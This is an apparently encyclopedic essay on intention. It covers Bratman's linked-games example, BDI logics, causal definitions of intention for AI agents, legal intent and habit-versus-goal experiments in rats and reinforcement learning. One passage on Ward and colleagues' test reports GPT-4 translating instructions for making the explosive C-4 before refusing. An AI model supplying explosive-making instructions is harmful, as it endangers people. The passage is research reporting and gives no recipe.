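If the player intended to hit each target, her intentions would not be strongly consistent and she would be irrational. But playing both games is reasonable, so she does not have both intentions. Since she has the same attitude to each target, she has neither. She nevertheless hits target 1 intentionally, so Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false.

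Bratman suggests that she might instead intend to try to hit each target, to hit each one if she can, or just to hit one of the two. He offers rough sufficient conditions to explain why she hits target 1 intentionally. She wants to hit it and for that reason intends to try, she hits it while carrying out that intention, she does so in the way she was trying to, and her success depends "in an appropriate way" on her skill. None of these conditions requires her to intend to hit the target. The word "appropriate" leaves a gap like the one in Davidson's theory, where a desire has to cause an action in the right way.

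Bratman also thinks skilled people do many things intentionally without intending each of them. A basketball player may intend to take a jump shot and know that this requires stopping on his left foot, without intending to stop on that foot. If he has recently injured it and notices that he is stopping on it, Bratman would still say he is stopping on it intentionally.

### The linked games as a decision problem

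Suppose that when the player plays both games, she has an independent chance of 0.3 of being on course to hit each target, and that only exactly one hit pays. Her chance of the reward is then

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The machines shut down with probability 0.09, and she misses both targets with probability 0.49. If she plays only one game, she can concentrate on it, and her chance of hitting its target rises to 0.35. Playing both games maximises her expected reward.

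This advice depends on the games being hard. A better player might have a chance of 0.6 at each target when playing both games and 0.65 when playing one. She would win with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 if she played both, so she should play only one.

The decision problem consists of the actions the player can take, the probabilities of their outcomes and the reward for each outcome. Decision theory requires some consistency, such as that her probabilities add up to 1 and her preferences be transitive. She meets these requirements, since she prefers exactly one hit to any other result and doesn't care which target it is. But nothing in the description represents an intention to hit target 1 or target 2, so Bratman's demand has nothing to apply to. Her choice could be treated as an intention to play both games, but she can carry out that intention, so it doesn't violate the demand. A player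 who irrationally intended to hit both targets could have the same probabilities, rewards and best action. The calculation supports Bratman's premise that playing both games is reasonable, but it can't show what she intends.

Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, ask whether decision-theoretic models adequately represent how people settle on plans in advance. Bratman thinks intending to hit a target differs from merely intending to try in how it affects a person's other intentions. Suppose hitting target 1 wins the player a ticket to a concert tonight, and hitting target 2 wins her a ticket to a play at the same time. If she intended to hit target 1, she would have to give up any conflicting intention, including an intention to hit target 2. She might also start working out how to get to the concert. In fact she keeps trying for both, and with only a 0.21 chance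 of winning the concert ticket, she has little reason to look up bus times.

In a footnote, Bratman describes cases of this kind as trying to achieve "two goals known to be incompatible". He does not define "goal", but he cannot mean the same by it as by "intention", because the player can reasonably have both goals but could not reasonably have both intentions. Under the definitions from reinforcement learning, she has only one goal, which is to maximise her expected reward. If a goal is a set of states, as Rolf and Asada treat it, she again has only one goal, the set of states in which she has hit exactly one target.

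In his course notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, Speaks (2004) uses "goal" in two ways to describe the example. He writes that the goal of each game is to shoot a certain target, which is a fact about the game whether or not anyone is playing. He then says the player knows that hitting one target and hitting the other are "incompatible goals", which is a fact about what she is pursuing.

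### Hitting one of the two

A defender of the Simple View can say that the player intended only to hit one of the two targets, and that this is all she did intentionally. Her intention is then consistent with her beliefs.

Bratman accepts this description of some other cases. Suppose two targets stand close together, and a woman with one gun is only skilled enough to aim at the pair. If she hits target 1, she has intentionally hit one of the targets but has not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. The same is true if she faces a single target and cannot see the label on the back identifying it.

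In the linked games, by contrast, she watches target 1 to guide one hand and target 2 to guide the other. When she hits target 1, she stops because she sees that she has hit it, not because a machine signals that she has hit one or the other. This is a good reply. If someone asked her Anscombe's question, "Why are you moving your left hand like that?", she would answer "To hit target 1", and "To hit one of the two" would not explain why she was following that target with that hand.

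### Whether trying involves intending

The same answer causes a problem for Bratman because it sounds like a statement of her intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later accepted that she moves her hand "with the intention" of hitting the target, but argued that the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean that a person intends the result, but in this case it means only that a desire for the result, which he called a "guiding desire", guides what she does.

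Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman's account multiplies states that resemble intentions and separates acting with an intention from intending. Defenders of the Simple View can avoid both problems by treating the guiding desire as an intention. The player then intends to hit each target, and the requirement that her intentions be consistent is a presumption that her circumstances override.

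Bratman also allows exceptions, since he says intentions should be consistent "other things equal". The two sides disagree about whether the linked games are an exception. Bratman argues that they are not, because the player only has to try to hit each target and would gain nothing more by intending to hit each. But as Speaks points out, someone who accepts the Simple View will probably also think that trying to do something involves intending to do it. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and Bratman concedes that this seems even more clearly true of intention. So his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already separate trying from intending.

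Speaks supports an exception by comparing the case with the paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, as most books do. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable. If the book makes 100 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Perhaps inconsistent intentions can be reasonable too. However, the author's beliefs conflict only when all are taken together, whereas hitting target 1 directly excludes hitting target 2. An author who believes two statements that she knows contradict each other is much harder to defend.

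Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, proposes a weaker demand that the player would meet even if she intended to hit each target. It forbids a person from intending two things if she believes that intending one would itself prevent the other. The player does not believe that intending to hit target 1 will stop her hitting target 2, because she will probably miss target 1. If target 1 were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, that intention would stop her hitting target 2, and the norm would forbid her from intending both.

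Núñez does not claim that this norm should replace the usual one, and it may be too weak to do so. Suppose a forgetful man accepts two dinner invitations for the same evening and intends to go to both. He knows he may well forget either one, so he does not believe that intending to go to one dinner will keep him from going to the other. The weaker norm permits his intentions, though he seems to be planning badly.

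Other philosophers think the player can partly intend to hit each target, much as someone can partly believe that it will rain. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and reject demands for coherence of this kind as a myth. According to them, a person has reasons to act, but no further reason to make her intentions coherent. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why someone should be consistent in a particular case, but replies that consistency is also one of the conditions for a planning agent to govern herself.

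### Whether intending requires belief in success

H. P. Grice and Gilbert Harman also reject the Simple View, but without relying on the example of the linked machines. They hold that a person intends to do something only if she believes she will do it. One of Grice's reasons is that this requirement explains why some conversations sound strange. If a man says he intends to go to a party, a friend says "I'll see you there", and he answers "I may not go", the friend will wonder what he meant.

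On this view, the player does not intend to hit the target even in a single game, because she doubts that she will. If she can still hit it intentionally, the Simple View is false. Davidson gave a similar example of a man who tries to make ten carbon copies on a typewriter and doubts that he can. If he succeeds in the way he was trying to, he has made ten copies intentionally.

Bratman doubts that intention requires belief, so he does not rely on this argument. He describes planning to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bicycle. He plans to stop even though he does not believe that he will. A defender of the Simple View can use the same example to reject Grice and Harman's requirement and keep her own principle.

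A weaker requirement would be that the person thinks success more likely than not. Bratman objects that people could then no longer combine their intentions into plans. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that he will stop at the bookshop and an independent 60% chance that he will ring his mother. The chance that he will do both is 36%, so he could intend to do each but not to do both, even though part of the point of having intentions is to build larger plans from them.

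If intending involves believing, that would explain why intentions should be consistent, since beliefs should be. But Speaks reports Harman's own observation that it is irrational to hope for two incompatible things, even though hoping for something does not involve believing it will happen. The linked games cast doubt on this observation, since the player can reasonably hope to hit target 1 and also hope to hit target 2. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes another objection from Bratman's later essays. People are sometimes wrong about what they intend, so a person's beliefs can be consistent when her plans are not, and we still do not regard her as rational.

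### Intentions made of desires and beliefs

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that people need a separate state of intention at all. He argues that a human intention is a desire in the right setting. Applied to target 1, his account implies that the player intends that the missile hit it if three conditions hold:

1. She desires that it hit the target.
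2. She believes that she is, or will be, in a situation where moving her hand in a certain way would make this more likely.
3. Once she believed she was in that situation, the desire and the belief would cause her to start moving her hand that way, without further reasoning.

These conditions hold for both targets, so she intends the missiles to hit each of them. She does not have to believe that they will. Sinhababu compares her to a basketball player who throws the ball from beyond the halfway line just before time runs out. The player knows that such shots rarely go in, but his teammates would be upset if he said afterwards that he had not intended it to.

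Sinhababu holds that people's intentions are usually consistent because their beliefs about what they will do are usually consistent. Someone who intends to be at the cinema from six to eight and at a restaurant at seven normally believes he will do both, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Such beliefs are possible but rare, so inconsistent intentions are rare too. The player doesn't believe she will hit either target, so on this explanation she has no reason to drop either intention.

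If this account is right, the decision problem already contains most of what an intention requires. The player's rewards correspond to what she desires, and her probabilities to what she believes. The problem leaves out the causal fact that these desires and beliefs would move her to act.

Bratman's main objection to such accounts is that an intention settles a question, while even a person's strongest desire can leave it open. Sinhababu replies that intentions are only as stable as the desires they consist of. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after the first, without learning anything new. The example shows that people sometimes reconsider without new information. But this is compatible with Bratman's claim, which is only that someone with an intention is disposed not to reconsider, since a strong enough change in desire can overcome that disposition.

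### Intending as a relation to action

Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, agrees with Bratman that people can have plans for the future but denies that a plan-like state of intention accompanies what they do now. He explains intending in terms of intentional action, just as one explains what a broken clock is by first explaining a working one. On his account, a person acts with the intention of hitting a target if she is hitting it intentionally or is botching an attempt to do so, and these two cases have no mental state of intending in common.

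On this account, the player acts with the intention of hitting each target. She hits target 1 and fails to hit target 2. Levy thinks it is perfectly rational to intend to hit both, and that Bratman introduced guiding desires only because his theory could not allow such intentions.

Levy's other main example is a person who suddenly reaches out and catches a flying ball. She catches it intentionally but without having planned to, and she may give up at the first difficulty instead of looking for another way. Bratman suggested that she might be following a general policy of protecting herself from flying objects. Levy answers that no one can be following such a policy the first time they catch a flying object.

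The linked games remain a problem for Levy if the player decides in the morning to play them in the afternoon. He defines an intention for the future as a state that, if it lasts, will lead a person either to do the thing intentionally or to botch it. Her decision meets this definition for each target, so in the morning she intends to hit both. Levy allows that intentions for the future may be plans of Bratman's kind. If they are, and if such plans must be consistent, she is irrational in the morning, even though she is planning to do something reasonable.

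### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, criticises two of Bratman's claims from the perspective of reinforcement learning. The first is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The second is that forming an intention makes people switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then use this model to simulate sequences of actions and compare their expected outcomes before it acts. Psychologists study such planning with tasks in which a person's first choice affects their later options. If people plan by simulation, a change in the probabilities or in the later rewards should change their first choice, and experiments often find that it does. The paper concludes that planning is this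 kind of simulation and therefore a form of deliberation. Since each simulation includes the means to an outcome, people choose means and ends together.

The experiments are good evidence that people consider means when they choose ends, which Bratman can accept. Someone may choose one holiday resort over another because it has a direct train. Bratman's claim is about what happens after she chooses, when she stops comparing resorts but still has to book a seat. The paper uses "planning" for the comparison that leads to a choice, while Bratman uses it mainly for filling in the details afterwards, so part of the disagreement is about the word. An agent that reran its simulations at every step and never treated an earlier choice as settled would be a clearer alternative to his account, but whether people are agents of that kind would still be an open question.

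The argument about the linked games doesn't rely on either of the claims that the paper attacks. It assumes only that intentions must be consistent. Bratman also thinks it is reasonable to play both games, so a simulation that favours doing so fits his view.

### Agreement on "intention" and "goal"

Philosophers agree on nearly all the facts about the linked games. The player is trying to hit each target, she doubts that she will hit either, and playing both games is a sensible way to get the reward. They disagree about whether she intends to hit target 1, and even those who give the same answer may have different reasons. Bratman, Grice and Harman all say she does not. If there is only one difficult game, Bratman allows that she may intend to hit the target, while Grice and Harman deny it. McCann's defence of the Simple View, Sinhababu's account and Levy's all imply that she intends to hit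 each target, but they disagree about whether intending is a distinct mental state, a desire in the right setting or, during the action, no single state at all.

Some of this disagreement is about which states to call "intentions", and philosophers could reduce it by speaking separately of trying, planning and expecting to succeed. But they would still disagree about whether people have a planning state that their desires and beliefs do not explain, and whether it is irrational for such states to conflict.

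"Goal" has received much less attention in this debate. Núñez reports that some philosophers think having a goal is the same as intending to achieve it, which makes the player's two goals two intentions. In Bratman's footnote, her goals are not intentions, and she can reasonably pursue both. Some formal logics require an agent's goals to be consistent, so a philosopher using them could not describe her as having both. A philosopher who writes that someone has two incompatible goals may therefore be accusing her of irrationality or only reporting what she is trying to do.

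## A dental patient who foresees pain without intending it

Suppose a dental patient books an appointment to have a decayed tooth filled, knowing that the procedure will hurt. She expects the pain as confidently as the filling, yet most people would say that she intends only the filling. The player of the linked games, by contrast, tried for two results that she doubted she would get.

Bratman's account of what intentions do supports the view that the patient foresees the pain without intending it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes three roles intentions have in his account: they give a person problems to solve, rule out incompatible plans, and lead her to keep track of whether she has succeeded. Because the patient intends to have the filling, she looks for a dentist, turns down a meeting at the same hour, and goes back if the filling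 falls out. She does none of this for the pain, and if the injection prevents it, she won't ask the dentist to try again to cause it.

One can also argue that the patient intends the pain. She considered it before deciding, so she decided on a filling that hurts, and people normally intend whatever they decide to do. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain how a person can decide on an option without intending everything they took into account about it.

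The distinction also matters for programs that plan. Suppose a cleaning robot's program records that its motor is noisy. If the program treated the noise as something to achieve, that would count against switching to a quieter motor. AI researchers have tried to state such distinctions exactly in logics of belief, desire and intention, known as BDI logics.

### Goals that an agent keeps

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, explain intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Their theory uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete course of events. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that she thinks might be the real one. From these she chooses some, and whatever is true in all the chosen worlds is her goal. She has a persistent goal that p if three conditions hold, which Creel and colleagues set out:

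1. She believes that p is not true now.
2. In every world that she has chosen, p comes true later.
3. She will not give up this choice before she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If the patient trips on a rug and lands in the dentist's chair, she has not carried out her intention to sit there.

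Condition 3 looks too strict, since a patient who learns that her tooth is healthy should stop pursuing a filling. Cohen and Levesque therefore let people adopt intentions relative to other beliefs and goals. The patient can intend to have the filling as long as she believes the tooth is decayed, and drop the intention if an X-ray shows it isn't.

The pain is a problem because she must think that every chosen world might be real. If she believes that fillings always hurt, then every chosen world with a filling also contains pain. The pain therefore meets conditions 1 and 2, but it can still fail condition 3. Suppose she hears on the way that the dentist has a new anaesthetic. She then stops choosing the pain, although she has not felt it and does not think it impossible, so it was not a persistent goal.

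Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that the definition rules out her intending the pain only if she at some point stops believing that fillings hurt. Whether she intends the pain today would then depend on whether she will one day change her mind about fillings, which seems irrelevant. The theory also makes everything she thinks inevitable one of her goals, including that the earth is round.

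Creel and colleagues also report Singh's objection that, on this definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose the patient has just rinsed her mouth and wants to rinse it again. Her goal would be to have just rinsed, but she believes that this is already true, so it fails condition 1. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of results. A lumberjack wants a deeper cut from his second chop than from his first, so he can intend both. Singh also showed that some persistent goals must come true even if the agent does nothing about them. Creel and colleagues prevent this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever, but they concede that some of the side-effect problem remains in their version.

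### A world with a painless filling

Rao and Georgeff follow Bratman in treating intention as a separate attitude. Their logic has three operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, each with its own set of worlds. GOAL(f), for example, is true if f is true in all the patient's goal worlds. Each world is a tree with a single past and a branching future, and the branches include the options open to her.

Cohen and Levesque require every chosen world to be one the agent believes possible. Rao and Georgeff instead require every belief world to contain a goal world, formed by removing the branches she does not want. Every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way.

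Suppose the patient has a single belief world. On one branch she goes to the dentist and has both a filling and pain, and on the other she stays at home and has neither. Cutting off the second branch leaves a goal world with a filling and pain, which satisfies the requirement. But the logic also allows goal worlds that are not part of any belief world, and one of these can contain a filling without pain. The filling then occurs in both goal worlds and the pain in only one, so she has the filling as a goal but not the pain. The same construction works for her intentions. If f stands for the filling and p for the pain, the formula

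GOAL(f) ∧ BEL(inevitable always (f → p)) ∧ ¬GOAL(p)

can be true even if she never stops believing that fillings hurt.

This construction shows how the patient can lack the goal of pain, but it doesn't explain why she lacks it. The logic equally permits a patient whose only goal world is the painful one, and who therefore has pain as a goal. The construction also applies to means. Suppose the patient believes that she must open her mouth to have a filling. One of her goal worlds can contain a filling done with her mouth shut, so she can intend the filling without intending to open her mouth. For Bratman this would be a fault in her planning, because opening her mouth is a means she knows is necessary. The logic treats the pain and the open mouth alike, as things she believes always accompany a filling.

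Logical consequences also remain a problem. Every logical truth holds in all worlds, so the patient intends that the filling will either hurt or not hurt. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this and point out that most logics of this kind share the defect.

Rao and Georgeff use "goal" more strictly than Bratman does. An agent's desires can conflict, but her goals are chosen desires that must be consistent with one another and that she must believe to be achievable. A painless filling can't be this patient's goal, because no branch of her belief world contains one. Bratman's player could have two goals that she knew to be incompatible, but Rao and Georgeff would count at least one of them as a mere desire.

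An agent can intend only what is also her goal, so she has to keep the goal for as long as she keeps the intention. How long that is depends on how committed she is. A patient who is what Rao and Georgeff call open-minded can give up the filling as a goal, perhaps because she would rather have the tooth out, and she then stops intending it. A single-minded patient keeps the goal and the intention until she believes that she has had the filling or that it has become impossible. A blindly committed patient keeps both until she believes she has had the filling.

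### Whether she would still go

A causal definition of intention identifies the results that give the agent her reason for acting. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, begin with a simple test. A person intends to cause a result by her action if another action would be just as good for her, as long as it was guaranteed to cause the same result.

Suppose the filling is worth 10 to the patient, the pain is worth −2, and staying at home is worth 0. Going to the dentist is then worth 10 − 2 = 8. If she would get the filling anyway, staying at home would be worth 10 and she would stay, so she intends the filling. If she would have the pain anyway, staying at home would be worth −2 and she would still go, so she does not intend the pain.

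Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a more complicated definition, on which later work builds. They describe a situation by variables, such as whether the patient has a filling and whether she is in pain. An agent intends to affect a variable by an action if it belongs to a set of variables that meets two conditions:

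- If the variables in the set had the values that the action gives them, some alternative action would be at least as good.
- No smaller part of the set is enough to make this true.

The set that contains only the filling meets both conditions. With the filling fixed, staying at home is worth 10, which is at least the 8 that going is worth, and with nothing fixed it is worth 0. The set that contains only the pain fails the first condition, because −2 is less than 8. With both fixed, staying at home is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the first condition holds, but the second fails because the filling alone was enough. The pain therefore belongs to no suitable set, and the definition agrees with the simple test. Without the second condition, the definition would count the pain as intended.

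The definition refers to sets because people can have several reasons for one action. Suppose the patient will also meet a friend near the surgery, which is worth 5 to her. Going is now worth 13. Staying at home would be worth 10 if only the filling were guaranteed, 5 if only the meeting were, and 15 if both were. She intends both because staying at home would be worth more than going only if both were guaranteed.

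Unlike Rao and Georgeff's logic, this approach distinguishes means from side effects. Suppose opening her mouth takes the patient a little effort. If a prop were going to hold it open anyway, she could save herself the effort, so she intends to open it. Pain can also be a means. A dentist who does not know which tooth is decayed may tap each one until the patient winces. If the bad tooth were going to hurt without tapping, he would not need to tap, so he intends that pain.

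### Cases that trouble the test

The definition gives a strange result when one thing that a person values causes another. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, a student can study for an exam, and the effort has a utility of −1. Studying will bring her good grades, worth 10, and the grades will bring her a job, also worth 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If she were guaranteed the grades, the job would follow, and not studying would be the better choice, worth 20. If she were guaranteed only the job, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. Guaranteeing both would make not studying the better choice, but so would guaranteeing the grades alone. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job, though she values it as much as the grades.

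Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Someone can then fix this feeling and the job without fixing the grades, and neither is enough without the other, so she intends to get the job. This is the right answer, but it depends on the modeler thinking to include the extra variable.

The choice of variables matters even more in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, but the trolley will hit a man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only one variable for both, she intends his death. Similarly, if a model of the dental patient's choice had a single variable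 for "painful filling", the patient would intend a painful filling.

What a person intends also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions are relative to a model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

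Ward and colleagues identify a separate fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner decide which value of a variable an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner choose the best value that the agent considers possible, so a surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends the cure and not the death that may follow. The fault appears with a program that recommends videos to increase watching time. The best outcome for the program is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the program can't cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends this outcome and does not intend that awake users watch the videos. Under Ward and colleagues' full definition, the program intends that awake users watch and does not intend that anyone falls asleep with the app running, because an agent can intend to cause only what its action would cause according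 to its own model of the world.

These calculations need the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find out for an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a behavioural test, in which observers fix a result and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from its default only when it strictly gains. The second assumption matters if the patient's pain comes from the drilling and would accompany a filling at home too. With the filling guaranteed, staying and going would both be worth 8, so her behaviour would reveal her intention only if she stays at home when going gains her nothing.

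They tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call the emergency services. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get him to seek help. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this awkward result means that the model had intended to teach him how to make explosives and had no reason to translate the instructions if he already knew.

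Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have identified the substance until the user named it, or that naming it led the model to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee the result. Similarly, if a stranger told the patient that she would get the filling even if she stayed home, she might stay there because the remark alarmed her.

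Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, takes a more quantitative approach to agents in Markov decision processes. He uses two measures: agency, which is roughly how far an agent's choices can change the probability of an event, and the intention quotient, which is roughly how close the agent's policy comes to making the event as likely as possible. If going to the dentist makes the filling and the pain certain and staying at home rules out both, the patient who goes scores 1 on both measures for the filling and for the pain. The scores therefore don't separate what she intends from what she foresees. The thesis also examines counterfactual scenarios, which can help to separate them. If an injection is available and she takes it, her intention quotient for pain falls to 0, while her quotient for the filling stays at 1.

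### Intended and foreseen results in law

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what a person aims at, from indirect or oblique intent, which extends to side effects she is almost certain to cause. Ward and colleagues' definition captures only direct intent. They summarise Hal Ashton's list of what a legal definition of intent for algorithms should do, which includes covering indirect intent. In one of Ashton's examples, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He would still want to destroy the plane if the passengers were going to die anyway, so by the causal test he does not intend their deaths. Ashton nevertheless counts this as murder by indirect intent.

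American law can also treat the dental patient as intending her pain. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites Wayne LaFave's treatise on criminal law, according to which someone intends consequences if she "knows that those consequences are substantially certain to result".

The law needs to consider both what people aim at and what they know will happen. If only aims counted, the bomber could truthfully plead that he had nothing against the passengers. If knowledge always counted as much as purpose, a dentist who knows that drilling hurts would intend to cause pain just as a torturer does, and only other considerations, such as the patient's consent, could distinguish them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a moral principle, the doctrine of double effect, that also relies on the distinction between aims and knowledge. It permits an action with a bad effect if the agent intends that effect neither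 as an end nor as a means, and the good effects outweigh it.

A still weaker standard requires only that a result be foreseeable. If one filling in a thousand leads to an infection, the infection is foreseeable, but the dentist neither aims at it nor expects it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act applies this standard to intention, so that a developer can be said to intend any foreseeable outcome that occurs. The paper calls this reasoning circular. It also reports a proposal by Ashton to base criminal liability on the indirect intent of an AI system's developers rather than on any intention of the system itself.

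Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They warn that this might protect people who use AI from liability where liability depends on intention, as it does in parts of copyright and criminal law. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives the example of libel. A public figure in the United States who sues for libel must show "actual malice", which nobody can show in a language model that generates a false statement about him. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care, or a presumption that actors intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. Then nobody would need to settle whether an AI system has intentions. But that presumption removes the distinction between the filling, the pain and the infection, so it suits rules about risk better than rules about purpose.

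*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test of how far an AI system behaves as if it had intentions. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* explains the reasoning behind it. Courts cannot observe anyone's mind directly, so they infer intent from conduct, patterns and context, and evaluators could do the same for machines. The test covers purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and behavioural coherence, five dimensions that its designers base on law.

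Temporal commitment resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistence, and the dental case requires separating purpose from foresight. A delivery robot might accurately predict that its route will damage a lawn, yet switch to the pavement as soon as the pavement is clear. It would show foresight of the damage but no purpose of causing it. If evaluators combined the five dimensions into one grade, this robot could get the same grade as one that drove across lawns in order to damage them but was bad at predicting when it would succeed.

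## Rats and game agents tested by changing the outcome

Ward and colleagues test for intention by guaranteeing a result and checking whether the agent still acts. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used a related test on rats, in which they make the result worthless. Langosco and colleagues instead moved the coin that a game-playing program had learned to reach.

### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the box and the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses regardless of what follows. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as it is hungry and the food arrives.

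In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates these explanations. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that the rats came to dislike them. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets. If a rat presses in order to get pellets, it should now press less, but if it merely responds to the box, it should press as before, because illness has never followed a press. Pellets have to be withheld in this last stage because otherwise any rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces something nasty.

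*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual control group, in which rats receive the same pellets and toxin injections as the other rats, but on separate days, so they don't come to dislike the pellets. Psychologists call the other rats' pressing goal-directed if they press less than the control group, and a habit if they press just as much.

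The result depends on both the amount and the kind of training the rats have had. The table compares two groups from a 1982 study by Adams with two procedures that Bouton describes.

| Training | Rewarded presses | Pressing after the food is spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, moderate | 100 | Lower than in controls |
| Adams, extensive | 500 | Same as in controls |
| Lever always active, in Bouton | About 360 | Same as in controls |
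| Lever active only during a 30-second tone, in Bouton | About 1,054 | Lower than in controls |

Bouton and his colleagues suspected that the rats in the last row stayed goal-directed because the food was unpredictable, since only half of the tones brought any. When they made every tone bring food but kept the total number of rewarded presses the same, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can rely on the result. He also reports that a habit does not erase goal-direction, which can return if the rat moves to a different box or receives food unexpectedly.

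A rat can be goal-directed in one movement and not in the next. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes rats that had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested on a full stomach, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. By the psychologists' test, the lever press was a habit and the chain pull was goal-directed, although the rats had used both to get the same food. Brain damage can also disrupt one kind of control and leave the other. After extensive training, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum press less for spoiled food, as if they had trained only moderately. After moderate training, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex keep pressing for it.

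Dickinson defines an action as goal-directed if it results from a representation of what the action causes and a representation of what that outcome is currently worth, in a way that makes the action rational. The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* quote this definition and match the two representations to a belief and a desire, which makes the definition close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason. Experimenters can test the belief separately by disconnecting the lever from the food. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed should then stop. This is similar to Anscombe's condition that a man who does P in order that Q must care whether P will bring about Q.

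### Stored and recomputed values

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the two kinds of behaviour correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free agent learns from experience how much return to expect from each action and stores only that number. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses this model to work out each action's value when it needs to choose.

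Suppose a pellet is worth 1. A model-free agent starts with a value of 0 for pressing the lever, and after each press it moves this value a tenth of the way towards what it received. After n pellets the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after ten pellets and more than 0.99 after fifty. If the pellets then become worthless while the agent is away from the lever, the stored value stays at about 1, because the agent changes the value of an action only after taking it, so it presses when it comes back. A model-based agent has stored that a press produces one pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. Once it learns that a pellet is worth 0, it calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press.

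The model-free agent also stops pressing eventually, because the test delivers no pellets. Its value for pressing falls to 0.9 after one unrewarded press and to 0.35 after ten. So psychologists compare the rats with a control group instead of just waiting to see whether the rats stop.

Daw and his colleagues suggested that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever gives the more certain estimate. Model-free values need a lot of experience to become accurate, so they take over only after long training. Model-based estimates become less reliable the further ahead the agent has to look. Drummond and Niv point out that this could explain the behavior of the rats with the lever and the chain, since the lever press was one step further from the food. A rat using only one system would have treated both actions the same way, continuing with both if it was model-free and dropping both if it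 was model-based.

Sutton and Barto define an agent's goal by its reward, however the agent learns. By that definition, both agents at the lever have the same goal, and the model-free one is temporarily pursuing it badly. By the psychologists' test, the model-free agent's pressing is not directed at any goal. Sutton and Barto's textbook contains both uses. Its chapter on psychology, quoted in the online post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, describes goal-directed behaviour as controlled by knowledge of what goals are worth and what actions lead to, and pairs it with model-based methods. In that chapter "goal-directed" refers to how an agent chooses, while in the rest of the book "goal" refers to the problem the agent faces. Knowing that a model-free agent "has a goal" in the book's usual sense therefore doesn't let a reader infer that it would stop if the goal lost its value.

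### Whether "goal-directed" means "model-based"

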